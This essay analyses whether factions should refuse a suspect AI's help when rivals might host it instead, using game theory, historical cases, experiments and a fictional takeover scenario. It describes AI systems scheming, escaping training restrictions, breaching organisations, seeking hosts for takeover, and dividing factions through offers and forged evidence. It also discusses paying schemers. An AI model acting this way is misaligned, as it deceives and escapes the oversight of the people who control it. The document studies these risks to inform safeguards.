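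Washington's sanctions and its offer of shared computing power keep many governments away from Agent-4, though Washington doesn't promise them access to later, better models. Governments that choose Agent-4 start by giving it low-stakes tasks, but as tension rises, many give it control of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 give themselves a 10% chance of takeover. Much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other, and they have not got into any country's nuclear command system. Veld thinks they would have succeeded with more time, so the low figure depends on the refusing side being about to have the strongest AI in the world.

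The AI Futures Project says the fictional plot is helped along by the assumptions that Agent-4 can keep its hosts from changing its aims, that AIs are very good at persuasion, that alignment is somewhat easier than in *AI 2027*, and that the American government is more competent. Veld says the events are what he thinks most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo says similar upheavals happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, but the players in those exercises are guessing too. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that the story relied too heavily on stolen weights and on governments' willingness to let AIs negotiate for them. Another thought the public would lose interest within a day.

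The story illustrates how refusal can lower the risk a lot even when *s* is close to 100%, if the substitutes are weak and the refuser is strong. At first it seems to favour people who expect a substitute, since Agent-4 would have had little reason to write to Brazil if OpenBrain had kept it running. But its new hosts are much weaker than OpenBrain. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 and nearly everyone dies. Here, a dozen other governments take it in, and the AIs settle for a deal. The two stories differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't measure how much refusal helps.

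### What the other party would need

Unlike coal or rifles, an AI can advertise itself. A faction that quietly refuses an AI's help can reasonably hope that its enemy never hears of the offer only if the AI has no way to contact the enemy. An AI that expects to be turned down may have written to both sides at the same time, and the faction would have trouble finding out, since the enemy has no reason to mention it.

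An AI can be easy to obtain once its weights have leaked. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. In Veld's story the American authorities get Agent-4 removed from the major platforms, but by then other people have copies. A model that its developer guards closely is much harder to get, but the AI's own help could make it possible, as it did for the Chinese hackers.

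A rival that obtained a frontier model's weights would still need the computing power to run it. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI machines they could identify and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Most governments could therefore run some copies of a frontier model, but nothing like the hundreds of thousands that do OpenBrain's research in the scenarios. A militia with the weights and a few dozen chips would get some useful advice but probably not a decisive weapon. Few rivals or third parties could get enough help from the AI to decide a war between major powers.

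Having a model also doesn't mean having its full help. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official who pays for Anthropic's model Claude at home says they get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on the Pentagon's own AI platform, where they can't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's estimate about ordinary office work. But if a rich military with willing suppliers has this much trouble, a cornered government improvising in wartime might take months to get much out of a suspect AI, unless it lets the AI set everything up.

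Whether the other party wants the AI is the hardest condition to judge, and the one factions are most likely to get wrong. Evidence that frightens one government may also frighten its enemy, unless the enemy hasn't seen it or interprets it differently, as Beijing does in the story. The enemy's alternatives matter just as much. An enemy with a strong AI of its own gains less from the suspect AI, and one that is about to lose may take help from anyone. So a winning faction should worry more than a losing one that its enemy will take the AI it refuses. This is a problem for the usual argument for accepting the AI's help, because the losing side is mostly the one that feels it has to accept.

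Finally, somebody might stop the other party from enlisting the AI. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so another state can watch them, threaten their owners or destroy them. Small groups with a few machines are much harder to find. The treaty at the end of Veld's story allows for this, since the intelligence agencies aim to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the world's total and can only hope they have succeeded. Intervention therefore works best against the hosts that could help the AI most.

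### Coal, arms and Claude

People claimed that "someone else will supply it" long before AI, and courts or researchers have checked the claim in a few cases.

When the US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, it said that refusing them would make no appreciable difference to emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. The leases would keep two mines running that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of American emissions in 2008. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, federal agencies had used this "perfect substitution" argument repeatedly.

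In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, rejected the bureau's assumption that other mines would replace the coal if it refused to lease the land. The court found the assumption irrational and unsupported by data. The bureau hadn't shown that other mines could produce another 230 million tons a year, or at what price. It had also ignored part of a government forecast it relied on, in which Americans burned 16% less coal when it cost 52% more in 2030. The bureau wrote that the replacement coal would probably cost more, but insisted that nobody would buy less of it.

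The ruling shows that *s* was below 100% and that the bureau had adopted that figure without good reason, but it doesn't show that *s* is low. The environmental groups that sued had given the bureau no factual support for their own view, and the judges didn't estimate how much substitution would occur. They told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the four leases in place. Mining had already begun under three of them.

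The economics of coal don't carry over well to AI either. Other mines can't fully replace lost coal because the replacement coal is more expensive, so buyers use less. Copying an AI costs almost nothing, so one faction's refusal doesn't make the AI more expensive for the next. Computing power and fear of the AI limit its spread instead. The judges' demand for evidence carries over better. An official who tells a president that the enemy will certainly take the AI should be able to say which computers the enemy would run it on and why the enemy would trust it.

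Arms embargoes come closer to the faction's problem, because some governments hold weapons back while others may sell them. Illegal sales are hard to observe, so *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara, 2010) uses the share prices of arms makers to look for them. It covers eight countries under embargo between 1990 and 2005 and focuses on days when fighting suddenly grew worse or eased. Worse fighting should benefit a company that is secretly selling, but not one that obeys the embargo, which may lose because the embargo will last longer. There was no significant effect across all the companies, but when fighting worsened, shares rose strongly for companies headquartered in countries with high corruption and little transparency about arms.

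Share prices reflect what investors expected, not how many guns arrived, so the study can't measure how much of the missing supply the smugglers replaced. It does suggest that the suppliers who ignored the embargoes were concentrated where oversight was weakest. If suspect AIs spread in the same way, careful factions would drop out and careless ones would remain, so the average danger of a substitute host, *b*, would be higher than the danger of a typical faction. That is the strongest support these cases give to a careful faction that wants to accept the AI's help, and it is a reason to work out who would step in before assuming an average host.

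In the most recent case, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, the supplier refused rather than the recipient. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. A judge in California sided with Anthropic in August over the broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one in September.

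Other companies took Anthropic's place. The Pentagon had already brought in Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic in July 2025, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, and it signed contracts with all three during the dispute. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

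Michael had every reason to make the move sound easy. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, describes a slower one. The department confirmed on 5 October, more than a month after its own deadline, that it had stopped using the tools. People familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked the day after Hegseth's order. They also said that Claude was embedded in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which conflicts with Michael's statement that the work on Maven had moved over months earlier.

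The supplier's refusal didn't keep AI out of the American military, but replacing the supplier's AI took more than seven months, even though the military is rich and had three alternative suppliers under contract. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". In a short war, a substitute that took seven months would arrive too late to matter. The substitutes were also different AIs from different companies, whereas an enemy that enlisted the AI a faction had refused would get the same AI, with whatever aims it has.

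During those months, the Pentagon kept using a supplier's model through a war, even though it had declared the supplier a danger to national security, because the model was useful and hard to remove. An enemy government might likewise keep using a suspect AI that it has publicly renounced. A faction that estimates *s* from its rivals' announcements would then underestimate it.

### The Song and the Jurchens

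Long before AI existed, rulers had to decide whether to accept help from allies they had reason to fear. In 1120 the Song dynasty, which ruled most of China from Kaifeng, allied with the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria. The Jurchens had rebelled against the Liao, the Khitan empire to the Song's north, and founded their own dynasty, the Jin. The Song had paid the Liao silver and silk every year for over a century to keep the peace, and it wanted back the border prefectures around what is now Beijing. The allies agreed to attack the Liao from both sides. The Song would recover territory and make its yearly payments to the Jin instead.

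Some Song officials saw the danger. Yuwen Xuzhong compared the plan to that of a rich man who hires a robber to help him take his poor neighbour's house, and then has the robber as his neighbour.

The Song armies failed twice in 1122 to take the Liao's southern capital. The Jin took the city, stripped it of much of its wealth and many of its people, and sold it to the Song. In 1123 the Song took in a Jin governor who had defected with his prefecture, then executed him when the Jin protested, but this did not satisfy them. The Jin captured the last Liao emperor in 1125 and invaded the Song that winter. In early 1127 they took Kaifeng and carried off the reigning emperor and his father, and the Song dynasty survived only in the south.

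Chinese writers have long blamed the alliance for the loss of the north, but refusing it would probably not have saved the Liao. The Jin captured the Liao's main capital in 1120 while still negotiating with the Song, and the Song armies contributed almost nothing afterwards. Refusal might have helped the Song by giving the Jin fewer quarrels to use as a pretext and less direct experience of how badly the Song fought. The Song could also have tried to keep what was left of the Liao as a buffer. In 1122 the Liao's rulers in the southern capital offered to submit in return for peace, but the Song commander turned their envoys away. Historians who are kinder to the alliance put more of the blame on the failed campaign and the handling of the defector. The Jin might well have invaded anyway once the two states shared a border.

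Nobody could have replaced the Song in this alliance, certainly not the Liao, whom the Jurchens had set out to destroy, so *s* was close to zero. Refusal would still have done little to stop the Jurchens, because they had their own army and didn't need the Song's. In the terms used for AI, *u* was high. A faction that worries only about who else might accept can miss this. But an AI that still has to find a host is weaker than the Jurchens were in 1120, so refusing it could achieve more than refusing them would have.

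## Whether one refusal changes what others do

Factions at war watch each other closely, so one faction's refusal may affect whether its rival enlists the AI. The earlier two-host example assumed a 20% risk from each host and 2% from an AI without one. Refusing lowered the risk from 32% to 15.5% when the rival was 75% likely to enlist the AI regardless. If the refusal makes the rival reconsider, and its chance of enlisting the AI falls to 50%, the risk after refusing is 11%. If the rival instead sees an advantage in enlisting the AI, and the chance rises to 95%, the risk is 19.1%. A faction that treats its rival's choice as fixed can therefore misjudge the risk after refusing by about four percentage points in either direction.

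### Two games

Suppose two factions, North and South, are at war, and a suspect AI has offered to help both. Each faction gets a score for how well it fares in each outcome, counting both the war and the risk of catastrophe. If both refuse, each scores 10. If both accept, each scores 4, because neither gains an edge and the AI is now working inside both factions. A faction that refuses while its enemy accepts scores 2. The factions' behaviour depends on the remaining score, which is for accepting while the enemy refuses.

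| North's choice | Score if South refuses | Score if South accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 2 |
| Accept, if accepting alone is worth 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Accept, if accepting alone is worth 8 | 8 | 4 |

If accepting alone is worth 12, North and South each do better by accepting, whatever the other does. Both accept and score 4, though they would have scored 10 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A public refusal by North doesn't help, because South would still accept, leaving North with 2.

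If accepting alone is worth 8, each faction does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. Once South sees North refuse, it prefers to refuse too. If neither can see the other's choice, each should refuse when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to refuse.

How dangerous the AI seems can determine which game the factions are in. Suppose victory with the AI's help is worth 15 and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Accepting alone is then worth 12 at a 20% risk of catastrophe and 8 at a risk of about 47%. If the other scores stay the same, a leader who puts the risk above one in three would refuse when the enemy refuses, and a leader who puts it below that would accept. North therefore needs to know how dangerous South thinks the AI is, which it can't reliably infer from its own fears.

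The speed of the other side's response also matters. If North accepts alone and South later follows, North scores at a rate of 12 until South catches up and 4 afterwards. Accepting alone then beats a lasting mutual refusal only if North's advantage lasts for more than three-quarters of the period that matters. Factions that can detect a breach quickly can therefore restrain each other even in a prisoner's dilemma, unless the AI can win the war before anyone reacts.

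A refusal also has to be believable. In the assurance game, North has no reason to cheat once South refuses, because it scores 10 by refusing too and 8 by accepting. But if North had secretly decided to accept, it would still want South to refuse, because it would then score 8 instead of 4. It would therefore make the same announcement as an honest refuser. South needs to see North do something a cheat wouldn't, such as hand over the computers the AI would have run on.

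### Whether racing makes rivals race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply similar reasoning to states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone scores 4 and its opponent scores 0.

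They then lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes a takeover by misaligned AI, malicious use and preventive war more likely. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, since rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres, so they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

On these numbers, though, a nervous state would still race, because racing never scores worse than holding back and sometimes scores better. Against an opponent that holds back, both choices score 3. Against one that races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the scores matters, but their order ties racing alone with mutual restraint. The game would be an assurance game if racing alone scored even slightly lower. They give a possible reason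 for this in a footnote, which is that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint depends heavily on the claim that a state which refrains from racing makes its opponents "substantially less likely to race". A state that races may convince its opponents that they must race to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is hopeless. A state that holds back can also try to stop its opponents from racing by cooperating with them or deterring them. They add that no real race to AGI was under way when they wrote, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. That was easier to argue in 2025 than after Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026.

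One objection is that some rivals will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain of this, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They are probably right in peacetime, but a government about to lose a war may be an exception.

But the chance of persuading a rival can make refusal more useful even if the rival probably won't be persuaded. Suppose there is a 60% chance that South will enlist the AI regardless, a 25% chance that it will copy North, and a 15% chance that it will refuse regardless. With the risks from the two-host example, the total risk is 33.6% if North accepts and 12.8% if it refuses, a reduction of 20.8 points. If South were 60% likely to enlist the AI whatever North did, the reduction would be 16.8 points. The chance that South will copy North therefore accounts for only 4 of the 20.8 points.

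### People and language models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a competitor's risk-taking. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half.

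Unsafe also paid better in the short run. If only one player chose it, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. If both chose it, each earned 2, compared with 1 if both chose Safe. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players who won or tied a race could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

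The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. On average, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The data didn't support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe roughly 56% of the time whether their maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their appetite for gambling in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's averages show more Unsafe play when the risk was low.

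After their predictions failed, the researchers ran exploratory analyses and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In one model, which also accounted for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. In the type of model the researchers had registered beforehand, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

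The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full model.

If people copy their rivals, visibly refusing or accepting a suspect AI's help could lead some others to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results don't show that one player's move causes the next. A setback in their experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the main danger of hosting a suspect AI, which is harm to other people. People who will risk their own £2 may be more careful with other people's lives, or less careful when losing means being conquered.

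A follow-up paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and of Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players. For two of the Gemini models, the best predictor was the maximum risk.

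Pham and colleagues reasonably call these findings exploratory. In a separate audit, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make plausible moves without tracking how the race stands. Governments may still ask language models how to respond to an enemy's refusal, and the advice could depend on which model they ask.

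### Who followed whom in 2026

Rival AI companies provided a partial test outside the laboratory in the summer and autumn of 2026. Some of their models had behaved dangerously, and several companies held back for a time. The comparison with a faction at war is loose because the companies were pausing their own projects in peacetime.

On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The two-week pause affected training meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

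Anthropic announced its pause after OpenAI did, but in July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Each company seems to have stopped because of its own accidents, so the pauses are poor evidence that one company's restraint produces another's.

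The events after Amodei's 12 September call for a slower pace provide better evidence. His plan began with embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors working inside AI companies, followed by coordination across the industry and then between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

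Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more reluctant, implying three days after Amodei's essay that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Meta was apparently willing to delay a model over its own concerns, but not because its competitors were holding back.

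Altman's pledge fits the assurance game, since one company moved first in public and its closest rival followed. But evaluators don't stop a company from building anything, so the pledge was a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than a pause would have been.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round the restrictions on its internet access during training. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, though it restricted access at first. Google may have planned the date long before, but OpenAI's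 problems did not lead it to wait.

On 29 September, Meta signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls and outside auditors. So far, the companies have matched each other's promises about oversight more readily than each other's pauses.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in an assurance game also stops holding back when it expects to be the only one doing so. Each company that adopts such a policy gives the others a reason to do the same.

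### An AI that bargains with one faction at a time

In the two games, the AI makes an offer and waits. A real AI could change its terms and approach the factions separately. Economists study this problem as contracting with externalities, in which one party (the principal) makes offers to several others (the agents), and each agent's welfare depends on what the others sign.

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general model of bargaining in which one party's agreement affects the others. In one application, a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. A competitor will enter the market only if enough customers remain free, so each customer who signs hurts those who haven't.

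Factions facing a suspect AI are in a similar position. A faction that refuses scores 10 if its enemy also refuses and only 2 if its enemy accepts. Suppose the AI publicly offers North a package worth just over 10 to it even if South accepts too. North takes it. South would now score only 2 by refusing, so the AI can win it over with a package worth just over 2. Neither faction has made a mistake, given what it was offered. But the AI has gained two hosts with packages worth just over 12 in total, while mutual refusal was worth 20 to the two factions together.

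With more factions, the AI's average offer can fall further below what each faction would get if all of them refused. Suppose there are five factions, and a faction that refuses scores 10 if all the others refuse, and 2 less for each one that accepts. The AI can win them over one at a time by offering just over 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. That totals just over 30, compared with the 50 they would have scored together if all had refused.

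Segal explains that the principal's profit is the total gain to all parties minus what the agents would have if they refused, so the principal benefits from making refusal worse. He assumes that the principal can commit to public offers, that the parties can compensate one another, and, for his main result, that the total gain depends only on how much trade there is. Under these assumptions, there will be too much trade if signing hurts those who don't sign, and too little if it helps them.

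Two features of the model fit a suspect AI badly. Segal includes the gain to the principal, here the AI, in the total, so an outcome can count as efficient because the AI wants hosts very much, whatever happens to people outside the deal. His result about too much trade also doesn't cover cases where it matters who signs, such as his own example of selling a single nuclear weapon to one of several nations. An AI's choice of hosts may matter in the same way.

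The AI also probably could not keep its promise to North, because a military advantage worth 10 to North disappears once South has the same help. The AI would have to offer something that keeps its value, such as medicine or protection after the war, or let North believe it would be the only host.

Secrecy would make deception easier but could make the low offer to South fail. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that these divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and agents hold "passive" beliefs, meaning that a surprising offer doesn't change what an agent thinks the others were offered. South won't be frightened by a generous offer to North that it doesn't know about. However, the AI could show South convincing evidence, real or forged, that North has accepted.

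The order of the offers matters too. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* derives an optimal order for a large class of these games. The principal ranks the agents and wins them over one by one, so that each will accept even if those further down the list refuse.

Factions that understand all this may still fail to hold together, as Genicot and Ray (2003) suggest in *Contracts and Externalities: How Things Fall Apart*. They assume that agents do better outside a contract the more of them remain free, and they rule out simple coordination failures among the agents. If the principal can approach each agent only once, it makes good offers to several at the same time and then contracts with the rest one by one, on terms close to the worst they could have had by staying free.

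If the principal can come back repeatedly, the agents can sometimes hold out, but they must eventually give in. The delay can be very long if everyone is patient, yet the agents still end up worse off than if all of them had stayed free. In the model, the agents gain nothing from holding out except the delay itself. Real factions could use the time to test the AI, build a better one or make peace, so holding out may be worth more to them than in the model. But the AI might also grow stronger in the meantime.

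### What a joint refusal needs

Factions can make themselves harder to divide by insisting on equal terms. To be sure of winning both North and South with the same package, the AI would have to offer each of them just over 10, which brings the total back up to about 20. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies what happens when a principal cannot offer different contracts to different agents. The effect depends on whether agents become more or less eager to trade as others trade. With the numbers here, equal terms would help the factions, provided that each published every offer it received.

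A guarantee for whoever refuses alone would have a similar effect. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) finds that, barring coordination failures, bargaining is efficient when no player's fallback depends on what the others do. If a neutral power protected South so well that it still scored 10 after North had accepted, the AI would have to offer South more than 10 as well, but few neutral powers could promise that much during a war.

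Smaller guarantees can work, but they can also backfire. Suppose protection raises the score for refusing alone from 2 to 5. In the assurance game, refusing is now best whatever the enemy does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faction now prefers to accept if its enemy refuses and to refuse if its enemy accepts. The likely result is that one refuses and the other hosts the AI, which is what people mean when they say someone else will take it.

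Penalizing hosts for accepting the AI's help works in both games. A penalty that costs a host 3 points makes refusal the best choice whatever the enemy does, because accepting then scores 9 or 5 against a refuser, depending on the game, and 1 against another host. Somebody has to be able to impose the penalty, as the fictional Washington tries to do with sanctions on Agent-4's hosts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a more violent form of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage or bomb one another's most dangerous AI projects. They think it might buy time, but that attacks on data centres could escalate to nuclear war. It also works only if every side already believes the threat. And as algorithms improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, leaving fewer targets.

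North gives up less by warning South than by refusing the AI's help. In the example with the one-in-three risk threshold, evidence that raised South's estimate from 20% to 40% would lead South to match a refusal instead of exploiting it. But North benefits from South's refusal in either game, so South has good reason to suspect a trick. South is more likely to believe tests that it can repeat on its own copy of the AI, though a published test can also teach the AI how to avoid being caught next time.

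Rivals may also need an alternative to the suspect AI, like the shared computing power and safer model that the United States offers in the AI Futures scenario. An alternative makes refusing more attractive without requiring anyone to punish the factions that accept the AI's help.

Factions can avoid refusing alone if each pledges to refuse only when the others do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works this way, taking effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. No state is bound while its rivals on that list stay free, but the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. A pact against hosting a suspect AI would have to take effect much faster, perhaps with only the main belligerents as members. In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence'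 dialogue amid AI tensions*. Governments could use such a channel to send a warning or a conditional offer to refuse, though it wouldn't verify either.

### Paying the AI to stay away

A faction that won't host the AI can still bargain with it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how an AI company might do this with a schemer, an AI that secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Redwood Research works on controlling AIs that may be misaligned.

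The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI can't sign a contract itself. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety research, demonstrate how it is misaligned, and reveal the security holes it knows about. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. An AI that wanted the money would then have a stake in humans staying in control long enough to pay it.

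Redwood Research expects such offers to appeal mainly to early schemers, meaning AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. These AIs will soon be replaced by more capable systems, which may not share their aims. They could try to help a successor take over and hope for a reward, but that successor doesn't exist yet and can't promise them anything, whereas humans can. More powerful AIs with unlimited ambitions would probably ignore the offer and try to take over.

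The greatest obstacle is trust. The AI may doubt that people will compensate it, and negotiating is itself a risk because the humans will remember what it admits, while it may not remember the conversation. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies promise to compensate an AI for revealing its misalignment, and thinks a record of keeping smaller promises to AIs would also help.

In a war, a refusing faction might pay the AI to name the others it has approached, say where its copies are running, and leave the enemy alone. Suppose having both North and South as hosts is worth 15 to the AI. Winning them costs it just over 12, so it gains almost 3. If the two factions jointly paid it 5 to approach neither, the AI would gain more, and the factions would keep 15 between them instead of 12. No payment would leave both the AI and the factions better off if having both as hosts is worth more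 than 20 to the AI, as it might be if the AI expected them to help it take over the world.

The arithmetic holds only if everyone keeps their word. North can't easily check that the AI isn't helping South, and copies running elsewhere may not know about the deal or consider themselves bound by it. Redwood Research suggests training an AI on documents about the agreement so that it remembers, but a refuser can't train copies it doesn't control. A faction that may not survive the war may also be unable to pay, so a neutral state or foundation would have to hold the payment. And if AIs learn that they can be paid for not helping an enemy, more of them may threaten to help one.

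## How the argument becomes an excuse for accepting

A faction has to estimate what would happen after a refusal when it badly wants the AI's help, and small errors in favour of accepting add up quickly. Suppose a fair estimate gives a 75% chance that someone else would enlist the AI, and a risk of catastrophe of 20% if the AI has a host and 2% if it doesn't. Refusing then lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points. If an adviser raises the 75% to 85% and the 2% to 5%, the benefit of refusing falls by half, to 2.25 points. Reasonable people could defend either change, so nobody may notice that both favour accepting.

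The replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", can be true. Andrew Fastow was the finance chief who helped the American energy company Enron hide huge losses before it collapsed in 2001. He said years later that Enron would have found someone else if he had objected, but that this didn't excuse him. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him alongside Boris Johnson. As British foreign secretary in 2016, Johnson defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by arguing that other Western countries would step in with fewer scruples, which is the careful-host argument applied to weapons. Such a claim becomes an excuse when the person making it would have gone ahead anyway, or has avoided finding out whether it is true.

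### Experiments with mice and vaccines

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think others would do the harm anyway. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a laboratory mouse die. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9% agreed when deciding alone, compared with 75.9% in a market.

Economists dispute what that gap means. The traders decided repeatedly while the people on their own decided only once, and Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later found that the gap disappeared when both groups repeated their decisions. The replacement excuse was also weak in this market. Each person could trade only once, so in every pair who made a deal, at least one could have reduced the number of trades by refusing.

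Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the excuse directly in a later experiment. They recruited 252 people, mostly students, and showed them a video of mice dying in a cage filled with gas. Of the 124 who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0% chose to kill it for €10. The other 128 decided in groups of eight. Each member voted privately and received €10 for voting to kill, and one such vote was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. In the groups, 58.6% voted to kill, and no group spared its mice.

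A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a €120 donation, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups unexpectedly played again, knowing what had happened to the first donation, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

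Other groups decided one after another and could see the earlier choices. In these groups, 72.1% kept the money, and almost everyone did so once somebody else had. A faction that learns its enemy already hosts the AI may feel much the same. The comparison is misleading because a second host can still add to the risk, whereas the donation was already lost.

The group members don't seem to have exaggerated how replaceable they were. Falk and colleagues asked them how likely it was that all seven others had made the unselfish choice, the only case in which their own choice mattered. In the charity experiment the true chance was close to zero, and almost everyone overestimated it. The researchers also asked 87 uninvolved people to guess, paying them for accuracy, and their average guess was about the same as the group members'. This is evidence against the idea that people who want something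 can't estimate the baseline fairly. But the group members had only €10 at stake, and nobody was trying to influence their estimates.

Even a fair estimate of what others will do can lead a group to an outcome that none of its members wanted. The researchers calculated from the choices and guesses in the mouse experiment that only 8.9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if they alone decided. If everyone had chosen as they would alone, nearly half of the 16 groups would have spared their mice. Instead, people expected others to kill, acted on that expectation, and so made it come true. Governments could do the same if each accepts a suspect AI because it is sure the others will. Their estimates of *s*, the chance that someone else enlists the AI, would then be accurate partly because they had all acted on them.

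Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in markets where each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each participant could trade one unit in the first market and three in the second. In the third, which was unrestricted, any participant could supply or buy everything, so nobody could stop a trade by staying out. In the single-unit market, 16% of participants attempted trades that brought the traders tiny gains at a comparatively large cost to the charity. In the three-unit market 32% did, and in the unrestricted market 83% did.

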